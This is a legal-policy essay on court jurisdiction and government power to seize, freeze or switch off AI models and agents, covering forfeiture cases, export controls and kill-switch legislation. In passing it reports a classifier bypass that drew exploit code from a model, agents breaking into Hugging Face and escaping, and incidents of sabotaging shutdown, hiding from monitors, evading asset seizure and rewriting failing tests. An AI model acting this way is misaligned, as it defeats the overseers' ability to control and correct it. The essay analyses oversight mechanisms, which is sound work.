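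The UK Supreme Court limited claims against unknown defendants in *Cameron v Liverpool Victoria Insurance* (2019). It refused to let a claimant sue an unidentified hit-and-run driver, because a defendant must normally have a way to learn of the case and nobody could deliver papers to the driver. Unidentified squatters can be sued because someone can pin the papers to the door of the building. A crypto wallet is more like the building, because anyone can send something to it. In 2022, judges in London and New York let claimants serve papers by sending digital tokens to the wallets of unknown defendants.

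An order against "whoever controls this wallet" should therefore work if a person has the key. If only an agent has the key, no person fits the description, and a judge cannot jail a program for contempt. An exchange or stablecoin issuer that knows of the order would still have good reason to freeze the coins.

In the Ooki DAO case, a court went further and gave judgment against something with no known legal form. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group whose members vote with digital tokens on how to run a program on a blockchain. Two founders had run a trading platform through a company and then handed control to the token holders, apparently to put it beyond regulators' reach. In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a US financial regulator, sued the DAO for offering illegal leveraged trades. It delivered the court papers through a help-chat box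 on the DAO's website and a post in its online forum.

Cryptocurrency groups objected that this was not a proper way to notify a defendant. Judge William Orrick told the regulator to serve the two founders as well, and accepted that the DAO was an unincorporated association, a status that California law gives to people who join together for a common purpose. No one appeared to defend the DAO. In June 2023 he entered a default judgment with a penalty of $643,542, a trading ban and an order to shut down the website. The shutdown order also covered the companies that hosted the site and registered its domain name.

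Ooki DAO is a useful precedent for an agent that a group of people run together, even if their names are unknown. It doesn't extend to an agent that nobody runs, because an association needs members. Although called autonomous, the organisation in the case consisted of people who voted, some of whom had discussed the lawsuit online. The enforceable part of the judgment again depended on ordinary companies, but a web host could not remove the trading program from the blockchain.

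### Penalties and agents

Noam Kolt, a legal scholar, argues in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) that the usual ways of controlling human agents may fail with AI agents. Employees work for pay and fear dismissal, fines or prison, but an AI agent has no salary to lose and no life outside its task, so there is little reason to expect a penalty to deter it. A system that plans ahead might account for the risk of seizure, but it could respond by spreading its money across more wallets instead of obeying the law.

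Taking an agent's money can still stop it from renting servers, even if the threat of seizure doesn't affect its behaviour. Deterrence has to work on the people around it. Kolt wants better ways to monitor agents and rules on who is liable for them. Hosting companies are an obvious place to start, since they take the payments and can ask customers to identify themselves. A company that risks losing its own machines has a reason to check who its customers are, although a bulletproof host's business depends on not checking.

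## How far does a court's power reach over weights and servers abroad?

Large hosting companies keep customers' files in data centres around the world, often in a country where neither the company nor the customer is based. A US marshal can't seize a disk in Dublin on the authority of a judge in Virginia. Whether that judge can still decide who owns the files on the disk depends on an early nineteenth-century rule and a statute that Congress amended in 1992.

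### The need for control

In *The Brig Ann* (1815), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a case in rem can proceed only if the thing is "actually or constructively within the reach of the Court". Officers had seized the ship but released it before the government filed its case, so the judge had no power over it. The rule makes practical sense because a judgment in rem is meant to bind everyone with an interest in the thing, and it achieves little if the court can't deliver the thing to the winner. Seizure also gives notice, since an owner whose ship is missing will try to find it.

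Before 1992, some federal courts held that they could not take control of property outside their own area, so the government often had to file several cases over one criminal operation. Congress then rewrote 28 U.S.C. § 1355, which now lets the government sue wherever "any of the acts or omissions giving rise to the forfeiture occurred". If the property is in a foreign country, subsection (b)(2) lets the government sue in any of those places or in Washington, D.C. The subsection does not mention control of the property, and the appeals courts disagree about the effect of that omission.

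*United States v. All Funds on Deposit in Any Accounts* (1995), known as *Meza*, concerned London bank accounts holding suspected drug money from the Cali cartel. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, held that Congress had not abolished the need for control of the property, but it found constructive control of the accounts. A British court had frozen them at America's request, and British officers had delivered the American court papers to the banks. Britain had "acted essentially as an agent of the United States", even though it had no duty to send any of the money to America.

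The D.C. Circuit disagreed in 2002, and the Third Circuit, which includes New Jersey and Pennsylvania, followed it in 2003. Both read section 1355 as enough by itself to give a court the power to order forfeiture. Barr and Colarossi (2026), in *High Seas Vessel Forfeitures Face Constitutional Headwinds*, quote the D.C. Circuit's view that foreign cooperation "determines only the effectiveness of the forfeiture orders", not the court's power to make them.

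### Megaupload's money

The Fourth Circuit, which includes Virginia, joined the majority in a case about the file-storage site Megaupload. After the indictment of January 2012, a Hong Kong court froze about $60 million belonging to Kim Dotcom and the other claimants, and New Zealand froze $15 million under orders that could last at most three years. The extradition hearings were repeatedly postponed at the claimants' request, and in July 2014 American prosecutors filed a civil case in Virginia against 48 assets in Hong Kong and New Zealand.

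In *United States v. Batato* (2016), the Fourth Circuit upheld the forfeiture by two votes to one. The majority relied partly on a senator's explanation that the 1992 amendment would help whenever a foreign government was willing to honour an American forfeiture order but needed one to act on. The majority took this as proof that Congress meant to give courts power over foreign property. But the Second Circuit had cited a treatise concluding from the same history that the provision might apply only when a foreign government is willing to help.

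The claimants also argued that they had too little connection with Virginia for a court there to take their property. The Fourth Circuit answered that they had run 525 servers in the state at a cost of tens of millions of dollars. It called the servers "the central conduit by which the conspiracy was conducted" and distinguished them from a single server that happened to be there. A French developer that rents thousands of chips in Virginia to run an illegal AI service would be in much the same position as Megaupload, even if its money and its master copy of the weights never left France. A developer that kept only one backup in Virginia would have a better argument that its connection with the state was too slight.

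Another objection was that an American judgment would only be advice to the courts of Hong Kong and New Zealand, and federal courts may not give advisory opinions. The majority replied that both places had already frozen the assets, so they would probably honour the judgment. For the same reason, the *Batato* claimants might well have lost under the Second Circuit's test too, so the disagreement between the circuits seems smaller than it first appears. The choice of test matters most when no foreign government has frozen the assets.

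Dotcom and the others never got a hearing on whether the money was connected to crime. Under the fugitive disentitlement statute, 28 U.S.C. § 2466, a court may refuse to hear a forfeiture claim from someone who knows of a related American arrest warrant and stays out of the country to avoid prosecution. The claimants argued that this denied them due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure. The Fourth Circuit held that they had given up their right to a hearing, because they could have had one by coming to the United States. It also reasoned that a court may presume property is connected to crime when the person claiming it refuses to answer a criminal charge.

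That presumption seems weak when a person is contesting extradition through the courts of the country where they live, as these claimants were. But the rule stands in the Fourth Circuit, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017. The rule can also apply to a company if its majority shareholder is a fugitive. A foreign AI company whose founder faces American charges and stays at home could therefore lose its chance to contest the forfeiture of its weights.

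### The two *Nasri* opinions

In *United States v. Nasri*, the argument about control became a constitutional one. Younes Nasri, a Canadian living in Dubai, was charged over Phantom Secure, a company that allegedly sold encrypted BlackBerry phones to criminals. The government sued for about $1.2 million in a Liechtenstein bank. Nasri did not surrender, so a judge in San Diego struck out his claim to the money on the ground that he was a fugitive. The judge did not decide whether the court had any control over the money.

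A divided Ninth Circuit panel ruled for Nasri on 29 October 2024 without hearing oral argument (*United States v. Nasri*, 2024). The government asked for a rehearing by a larger group of judges. On 9 September 2025 the panel withdrew its opinion, barred courts in the circuit from citing it as precedent, and said it would hear argument and write a new one (*United States v. Nasri*, 2025). The same order dismissed the government's request as moot.

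The panel issued its new opinion on 2 September 2026 and was again divided. According to Law360's *Split 9th Circ. Curbs Foreign Asset Forfeiture Without Control*, the court held that due process requires at least constructive control over a foreign defendant's property. Ross (2026) summarises the separate opinions in *Fancy timepieces, traitors, and lengthy footnotes*, written for the Institute for Justice, which campaigns against civil forfeiture and supported the claimants in *Batato*. One judge would have treated any judgment without actual control as advisory. Another thought constructive control was enough to keep a judgment from being advisory. The dissenter would have deferred to Congress on a matter of foreign policy. No petition for rehearing of the 2026 decision is publicly known.

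A Tampa defence firm's guide, *In Rem Jurisdiction in Civil Asset Forfeiture Cases*, explains that the majority adopted the test from *Meza*. The majority was concerned that people elsewhere with a claim to the money might never hear of the case if nobody had seized it. For the same reason, Nasri could not waive the requirement on their behalf. The court must also establish control before it can strike out a fugitive's claim.

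The decision binds federal courts in California and Washington state, where several leading AI laboratories and cloud companies are based. Prosecutors can partly avoid it because section 1355(b)(2) always lets them file in Washington, D.C., but a judge there may soon have to consider due process too. US forces seized the Skipper, an oil tanker, on the high seas in December 2025, and its owner has asked the court to dismiss the forfeiture case against it. Barr and Colarossi point out that no foreign government took part in the seizure and that the complaint alleged no link between the ship and the United States. The motion was still pending in June 2026.

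Lower courts have not agreed on how much foreign help amounts to constructive control. Alberts (2025), in *US Court of Appeals shakes up overseas forfeiture*, collects the few examples. An Arizona court found no control over aircraft in Mexico, because the Mexican authorities were helping the investigation but had not seized the aircraft. A Florida court found a Bermudian order freezing assets sufficient, although Bermuda had acted without an American request. A New Jersey court wanted more than a freeze and relied on an Emirati official's promise that an American forfeiture order would be carried out. Alberts, who advises clients resisting forfeiture, thinks the test is hard to meet, but the Bermudian case suggests that it can be fairly easy to meet once a foreign court has acted.

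### Where is a model?

All these cases involved property with an obvious location, whereas model weights may have several locations. If each stored copy is separate property, the simplest answer is that each copy is located where its disk is. A model with copies in three countries would then be three pieces of property, and a court's control over one wouldn't give it control over the others.

Jurisdiction is harder to settle when a weight file is stored in pieces across several countries. Storage companies often split a large file across different machines and add spare pieces in case some fail. Suppose a company stores a weight file as ten pieces in five countries, two in each, and any six can rebuild it. Making the file unusable would require seizing the pieces in at least three countries, because seizing them in two would leave six. If there were no spare pieces, seizing those in one country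 would be enough. None of the countries would have a working model on its territory, so a court might reasonably look instead to the company that can put the pieces together.

American courts have had to decide whether a warrant for evidence reaches data stored abroad. In 2016 the Second Circuit held that the government could not use a warrant to make Microsoft hand over emails stored in Ireland. The next year a magistrate judge in Philadelphia ordered Google to comply with warrants for data that its systems moved between countries automatically, sometimes in pieces. The judge reasoned that any invasion of privacy would happen in the United States, when the FBI read the messages. Congress settled the question for evidence in the CLOUD Act of 2018, which requires a provider to disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control" wherever the data is.

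The CLOUD Act helps prosecutors get a copy of the weights, but it doesn't deal with ownership. A prosecutor could still cite it to argue for constructive control, because it shows that Congress regards a cloud company as controlling data on its foreign servers.

### A model in Ireland and Singapore

Suppose a Turkish company defrauds investors in Virginia and spends the money training a model. The company stores one copy of the weights in Ireland and another in Singapore, both with a cloud provider based in Virginia. Section 1355 allows a case in Virginia because part of the fraud happened there, and under *Batato* the court does not need to control either copy. If the cloud provider were based in Seattle and prosecutors sued there, they would have to show the control that *Nasri* requires.

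Several parties have some control over the files. The customer can download or delete them from Turkey. The cloud company's engineers can probably lock both copies from an office in the United States. Its Irish and Singaporean subsidiaries may own the machines, and local courts can order those subsidiaries to act. If the customer encrypted the weights and kept the key, the cloud company can't run the model, but it can still block the customer's access to the files.

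Prosecutors would argue that the court has constructive control through the cloud company, because it can punish the company for disobeying. That is a stronger position than in *Meza*, where Britain could have withdrawn its help. The customer would answer that the cases about property abroad depend on a foreign government's help, and that an Irish court could order the subsidiary to release the file. No court is known to have decided the point for cloud storage. A judge would probably accept the prosecutors' argument if the company had already locked both copies, but would be more doubtful if the company said that Irish law prevented it from locking them.

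| Step | Effect on the model | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|
| CLOUD Act warrant for the files | The FBI gets a copy | Both originals stay in use |
| American order to lock the account | The customer loses access to both copies | Ownership is unchanged |
| American forfeiture judgment | Ownership passes, as far as American law is concerned | Irish and Singaporean courts need not recognise it |
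| Irish or Singaporean freezing order | Binds the people who run the machines there | Has no effect on the other copy |

An order to the company would therefore be enough to stop the model from running on its machines, possibly within minutes. But the order might not change ownership of the weights permanently, because a Turkish bank that had lent money against them could still ask an Irish court to recognise its rights, and that court could ignore the Virginian judgment.

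Prosecutors might try to avoid the problem by moving the property. *In Rem Jurisdiction in Civil Asset Forfeiture Cases* reports that agents email American warrants to offshore cryptocurrency exchanges, which often send the coins to a government wallet for fear of American penalties. The government then has actual control of the coins and can file its case. Using the same method on weights would give the court control of only the FBI's copy, and the other two copies would still be abroad.

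### Asking the other country

To freeze property abroad, the Justice Department ordinarily sends a request under a mutual legal assistance treaty to a designated office in the other country, whose lawyers then ask a local court for a freezing order. Without a treaty, an American court can send a letter rogatory, which formally asks a foreign court for help as a courtesy. The Justice Department (1993) told its prosecutors that the United States "depends on the host country to seize or restrain the property", and this has not changed.

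Ireland has a general treaty of this kind with the United States. Singapore's long-standing forfeiture agreement covers drug cases, so in a fraud case the United States would probably have to rely on Singapore's own statute. Countries usually require that the conduct also be a crime under their own law. Fraud easily meets that requirement, but a new offence about AI models might not.

Treaty requests are slow. A 2013 review for President Obama found that the United States took about ten months on average to answer foreign requests for online records. A thief may need only hours to copy a large model, so prosecutors would do better to have the cloud company lock the account first, then use the treaty to keep it locked.

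Even if the forfeiture succeeds, the United States may not get the property. Under the treaty in *Meza*, each country disposed of forfeited assets under its own law, and Britain could have kept all the money. Governments can easily split money, but if Singapore forfeited the servers holding the Turkish company's model, it might end up owning a working copy. A government that wanted the weights destroyed would need to get Singapore's agreement in advance.

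When money is held in a foreign bank, 18 U.S.C. § 981(k) lets American prosecutors take an equal sum from an account that the bank keeps in the United States, without the other country's consent. *Attorney for International Seizures in the United States*, a page on a Tampa firm's website, says they must first show that no treaty or foreign procedure would work. This power could reach the income from an illegal AI service but not its weights, because the bank's American account holds nothing equivalent to them.

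The U.S. Code's *Enforcement of foreign judgment* (28 U.S.C. § 2467) lets a federal court enforce a final forfeiture order from another country if that country has joined the UN convention on drug trafficking, as nearly all have, or has a suitable treaty with the United States. The Attorney General must first certify the country's request, and no court can review that decision. The judge must then enforce the order unless there is a serious defect, such as fraud, inadequate notice or the foreign court's lack of jurisdiction.

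The conduct must also be grounds for forfeiture under American law if it happened in the United States. Suppose a British court convicts someone under the new offence of possessing an image generator made to produce child abuse images, and the weights are on a server in Oregon. Section 2467 would probably apply if the offender had used the model to make illegal images of real children. It might not apply if only possession of the model was proven, because federal law has no matching offence.

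Within the European Union, countries have much less discretion to refuse each other's orders. Under a 2018 regulation, a French court can send a standard certificate to the Dutch authorities, who may refuse only on listed grounds. For 32 types of serious crime, including fraud and computer crime, they can't refuse because the conduct is legal in the Netherlands. In urgent cases they have 48 hours to decide on a freezing order and another 48 to carry it out, which is very quick compared with treaty requests. The regulation covers only orders from criminal proceedings, so it would not help with a purely civil claim. Ireland and Denmark did not take part when the EU adopted it, so a French order against a server in Dublin may have to use an older procedure.

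### Orders that cover the whole world

A court with power over a company can order it to act worldwide, without involving other governments. In *Google v. Equustek* (2017), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order requiring Google to remove the websites of a company called Datalink from its search results in every country. Equustek, a small Canadian manufacturer, had accused Datalink, its former distributor, of using its trade secrets to make a rival product. Datalink left British Columbia and kept selling online in defiance of court orders. Google had removed 345 of Datalink's web pages from results on google.ca, but people could still find them through Google's other sites. The majority thought a narrower order would not work, and noted that Google could return to court if complying would break another country's law.

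The EU's Court of Justice took a more cautious view in *Google v. CNIL* (2019). The French data-protection authority had fined Google €100,000 because it removed links about individuals from its European sites only. The court held that EU law required removal across the EU, with measures to discourage European users from getting round it, but not elsewhere. It reasoned that countries balance privacy against access to information differently. But it left national authorities free to order worldwide removal after weighing those interests.

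The two rulings can be reconciled. Most countries protect trade secrets, so Canada's order was unlikely to conflict with other countries' laws, but many do not recognise a person's right to be removed from search results. On this reasoning, a court would have good grounds to order a cloud company to lock stolen weights in all its data centres. It should be more reluctant to order the worldwide deletion of a model that breaches European data-protection law, because the same model may be lawful in Singapore or Brazil.

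### When the other country refuses

Google challenged the Canadian order in a federal court in California, which ruled in late 2017 that the order was unenforceable in the United States because it conflicted with an American statute protecting online services. The Canadian court refused to change its order in 2018. It could still punish Google in Canada, where Google had a business to protect.

American courts have used the same kind of pressure. In 2019 the D.C. Circuit upheld fines of $50,000 a day against Chinese banks that refused to hand over records in a sanctions investigation, although the banks said Chinese law forbade it. A cloud company that received an American order to lock a model and a foreign order to release it could face penalties whichever it obeyed. European companies already face a similar conflict, because weights may contain personal data and EU law doesn't recognise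 a foreign court's demand for such data unless a treaty supports it, though a company might find another legal ground for the transfer.

If the host company has no business in the United States, this kind of pressure fails. A court that follows *Batato* might enter a forfeiture judgment, but nobody would carry it out, and a court that follows *Nasri* could not enter one. FBI agents might be technically able to delete the files remotely, but the warrants they use against botnets don't clearly extend to computers abroad, and the other country could treat the operation as a crime or a violation of its sovereignty. The United States would be limited to measures at home, such as redirecting a .com name, blocking payments and refusing to export more chips.

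Even a judgment that nobody enforces could deter American companies from buying the model, and the government could act on it if a copy later reached the United States. But a single uncooperative country can undo much of what the others achieve. If the Turkish company also had a copy on its own server in Ankara and the Turkish authorities declined to act, locking the files in Ireland and Singapore would force the company to look for a new host but leave it with the model.

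## Can a government switch off or take over a model without forfeiting it?

A company can stop a model by locking it in its own data centres, which doesn't change who owns it. A government that only wants a model switched off therefore doesn't need forfeiture if it can order the company to do this under another power. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used its export-control powers in this way, and two of Anthropic's models went offline worldwide.

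### The letter of 12 June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that defend software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon found a way round the classifiers. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government then learned of the researchers' report.

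On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before exporting either model or transferring it to any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The letter did not order a shutdown, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

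Lutnick's message was an "is informed" letter. Export controls normally work through published rules about goods, destinations and customers. With this kind of letter, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, can privately tell one company that it now needs a licence for something previously unrestricted, with immediate effect. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. No earlier letter had covered every foreign national in the world.

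*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the two provisions the letter cited. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before.

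Neither provision fits the letter well. The first concerns a short list of countries, but the letter also covered a Canadian accountant. The section containing the second requires an interagency and public-notice process, and four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether his department had followed it. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked whether other models had the same capability.

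### Is using a hosted model an export?

Under the deemed-export rule in the export regulations, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule could plausibly apply if an Anthropic engineer from India worked directly with Fable 5's weights. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls weights the cleanest fit for export controls because they are the technology itself. But ordinary customers send questions to Anthropic's servers and get answers without ever receiving the weights.

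The Commerce Department had long taken the view that this kind of remote use is not an export. According to Mayer Brown, the department said so about cloud software in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website when it wrote to Anthropic. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. The bill would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

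The government's best counter-argument is that selling access could give away the technology, because customers can copy a model through its answers, a process called distillation. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of copying Claude this way. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that the regulations already deal with a similar case. The deemed-export rule leaves out object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from it.

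Rozenshtein suggests the government could also argue that some of a model's answers are controlled technology, such as information needed to develop hacking tools. However, the letter restricted the models and did not mention particular answers. Overall, the department's authority seems reasonably strong over the weights and the employees who handle them, but doubtful over customers. The models went offline because of the restriction on customers.

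No court has decided the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. It argued, among other claims, that the directive exceeded the export-control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from the company's lawyers, records that the case ended after access returned. The next developer to receive such a letter will face the same uncertainty and, because criminal penalties are possible, will probably also comply first.

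### Was the order justified?

David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, gave the fullest public account of the government's reasons, which Rozenshtein summarises. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a serious bypass, that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the model or withdraw it, and that the company had refused. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, denied that the letter was a reaction to a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. He told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risk of letting the model spread, according to S&P Global (2026). He added that, unlike licence applications, "is informed" letters do not need sign-off from other departments.

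Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had revealed only minor, already known vulnerabilities. It later found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the one exploit. The company argued that if a bypass like this justified a recall, no developer could release a new frontier model. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position.

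Anthropic had an obvious interest in these results, but outsiders can repeat the tests because the other models are available to them. The company seems to have the better case on what this particular bypass revealed. But the government's wider worry was reasonable, because Fable 5 was the same model as Mythos 5 behind a set of filters, and Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually get past such filters altogether. Officials had to judge how soon that might happen and how much damage it would do, and neither side could settle those questions by examining one report from Amazon.

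Access to the models returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic had also promised to give the government earlier access to future models and to provide staff and computing power for testing them.

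The letter therefore gave the government a strong bargaining position as well as a way to switch off a model. According to S&P Global, Kessler also told the committee that developers now know BIS can restrict access to their models if they don't cooperate voluntarily. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) notes that OpenAI staggered the release of GPT-5.6 that same month at the government's request, without an order.

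A letter like Lutnick's works only if the company controls every copy of the model. Such a letter could not recall an open-weight model from people who had already downloaded it, and the export regulations exempt software that is widely available.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Anthropic said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair process set by statute. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would create one kind of process. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who had signed the letter to Lutnick, introduced it in the House on 23 July with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. OpenAI had disclosed two days earlier that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, but the draft of the bill is dated 13 July, before either company had made the intrusion public.

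The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover AI systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing at current American cloud prices. It would apply to a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses would be exempt. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update these definitions every year.

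Covered companies would have to be able to stop the model from producing outputs, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary could order any of these steps after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. There are four kinds:

- Someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
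- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The last of these is very broad. It has no minimum level of harm, so it could cover a programming agent that rewrites a test it can't pass. The main safeguard is that the Secretary's order must be proportionate to the incident.

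In other respects the bill is narrow. It would probably not have authorised the June directive, because getting round a filter is not one of the four incidents unless serious harm follows. Read literally, it would not have covered Fable 5, because a model released in June 2026 had no revenue in 2025. It is also unclear whether the bill would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion. The agents had arguably left "structured testing" once they escaped onto the internet, but one of the models was an unreleased prototype that had earned nothing. The Secretary could remove the revenue problem by changing the definitions, and would need to, because a developer may understand a new model least in its first months.

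A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry (the records of what the system did), tell users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The Secretary would then verify compliance through an audit, inspection or other forensic review. The duty to preserve weights is the opposite of what a model deletion order requires. Preserving the weights keeps the evidence and lets the company restart the model if the order was a mistake, but a dangerous model would continue to exist.

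The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order. This is more recourse than Anthropic had in June, because Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary rules on court review of agencies.

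The maximum penalty would be $2 million for each day of a violation, or $20 million a day for breaching the emergency provisions. At the higher rate, a company that only just met the $500 million revenue test would owe a year's revenue in 25 days. The largest developers could afford to disobey for much longer, so the government might prefer to seek a court order, which the bill also allows.

Congress has not passed the bill, which was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, then newly elected to House Democrats' fourth-highest post, wants it passed before the new Congress meets in January. In September, Senator John Kennedy also planned to introduce a kill switch bill, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no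 timetable for a vote.

### Stopping powers elsewhere

The European Union's 2024 AI Act already gives national authorities powers of this kind. Under article 79, if an AI system breaks the Act and presents a risk, the authority must tell the company responsible to bring it into compliance, withdraw it or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company does not, the authority must itself restrict or remove the system. "Recall" includes disabling a system that customers are already using.

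Article 93 lets the European Commission require the developer of a general-purpose model, such as those behind chatbots, to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses can face a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers come from product-safety law, and a deadline measured in working days suits ordinary products better than an agent that is breaking into computers. The Act also requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, but Perez points out that no public authority has the power to use it.

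South Korean agencies have a faster power. Under Article 60 of the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency can require a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build an emergency shutdown, so an agency could order one from a company that has no means of carrying it out. Perez also doubts that a power spread across the whole government would work in an emergency, since no particular agency is responsible for preparing to use it.

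California nearly imposed the shutdown duty that Korea lacks. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the training run, the model and every derivative they controlled. Developers would also have had to state in advance when they would carry out a shutdown, and to consider whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure.

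| Law | Who decides on a stop | Trigger | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, article 79 | A national authority | The system breaks the Act and presents a risk | Fix, withdraw or recall it |
| EU AI Act, article 93 | The European Commission | Enforcement against a general-purpose model | Restrict, withdraw or recall it |
| Korea, article 60 | The head of any central agency | Imminent harm to life or body | Activate an emergency shutdown, unless it has good cause not to |
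| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Mainly the developer | Conditions the developer sets in advance | Keep the ability to shut down fully |
| AI Kill Switch Act (pending) | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident | Stop or limit the system and keep the weights |

Such powers are rare. Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stopping requirements in only seven: the EU AI Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean laws, one Vietnamese law and California's AI Transparency Act. The Californian requirement is modest. A developer must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has altered the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated.

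None of the forty explains how to stop an agent that runs in several places at once. Perez lists six points at which someone could intervene, including the model, the agent's access to tools, the servers and the power supply. Stopping the model does not cancel instructions it has already issued, and shutting down the agent's server leaves the model available to restart the agent elsewhere. The AI Kill Switch Act would not solve this problem, because it gives the Secretary no power over the separate company that rents out the servers.

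### How often does anyone stop a harmful system?

Perez also studied what happened in practice, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms. He took the May 2026 version, set aside 80 incidents to develop his categories, and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. He settled their disagreements by rules he had fixed beforehand. After removing cases where AI was incidental to the harm, he had 1,213 incidents.

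In 972 of these, about 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm. When something did, it was usually a decision by the company, a regulator or a court. Automatic technical cut-offs accounted for only 32 of the 241 stops.

Perez judged that in 340 of the 972 unstopped incidents, somebody could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, a stop would have been possible if somebody had put the means in place. He judged that 506 of these lacked a legal power and 126 lacked the technology. For agents, the technology was missing more often than the legal power. Agents are systems that act over several steps with little supervision, and Perez includes self-driving cars among them. Of the 35 agent incidents in which the means of stopping were missing, 30 lacked the technology. A law that only lets officials order a shutdown would have done little in those 30 cases,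 which is an argument for the bill's requirement that companies first build the ability to stop their systems.

The 80 per cent figure does not measure how often people fail to stop AI systems in general. The database collects incidents in which something went wrong, so a system that someone switched off in time is unlikely to appear in it. Perez also counts a system as not stopped if it was withdrawn only after the harm was complete. For example, when a security robot ran into a small child in a Californian shopping mall, the mall took its robots out of service within days, but the incident is among the 972.

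The division between legal and technical causes is less certain. The two models' answers matched in 80 per cent of cases on what stopped a system, but in only 60 per cent on whether a stop was feasible. Perez also rechecked 24 difficult cases where the answers had matched, and changed five. Most importantly, he decided in advance to treat deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem, although he accepts that no one can reliably screen it beforehand. Classifying deepfakes as a technical problem would make the legal share much smaller.

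### Freezing a model and taking ownership of it

An order to stop a model leaves its owner in control of it, but a government at war, or one that fears a rival's model, may want to lock the owner out indefinitely or run the model itself.

After declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat, the President can use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to freeze property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. A freeze stops people from dealing with the property but doesn't change who owns it. If a Chinese developer kept its weights with an American cloud company, a freeze would stop the cloud company from running the model for the developer or sending the files back, but the developer would still own them.

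This power doesn't cover property with no foreign interest, so it is of little use against an American laboratory. Under *Van Loon*, code that nobody controls may not be property. Congress has also barred the President from using the statute to restrict "informational materials" such as books and films. According to the essay in the Harvard Law Review, Fable 5 and its answers arguably belong in that category.

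Confiscation, which lawyers call vesting, makes the government the owner. Since 2001 the same statute has allowed it only during armed hostilities involving the United States, or after a foreign state or foreign nationals have attacked the country. The President can then take the property of foreign persons, organisations or countries that planned, authorised, aided or took part in the hostilities or attack. President George W. Bush used this power in March 2003 to take about $1.7 billion of Iraqi money frozen since 1990.

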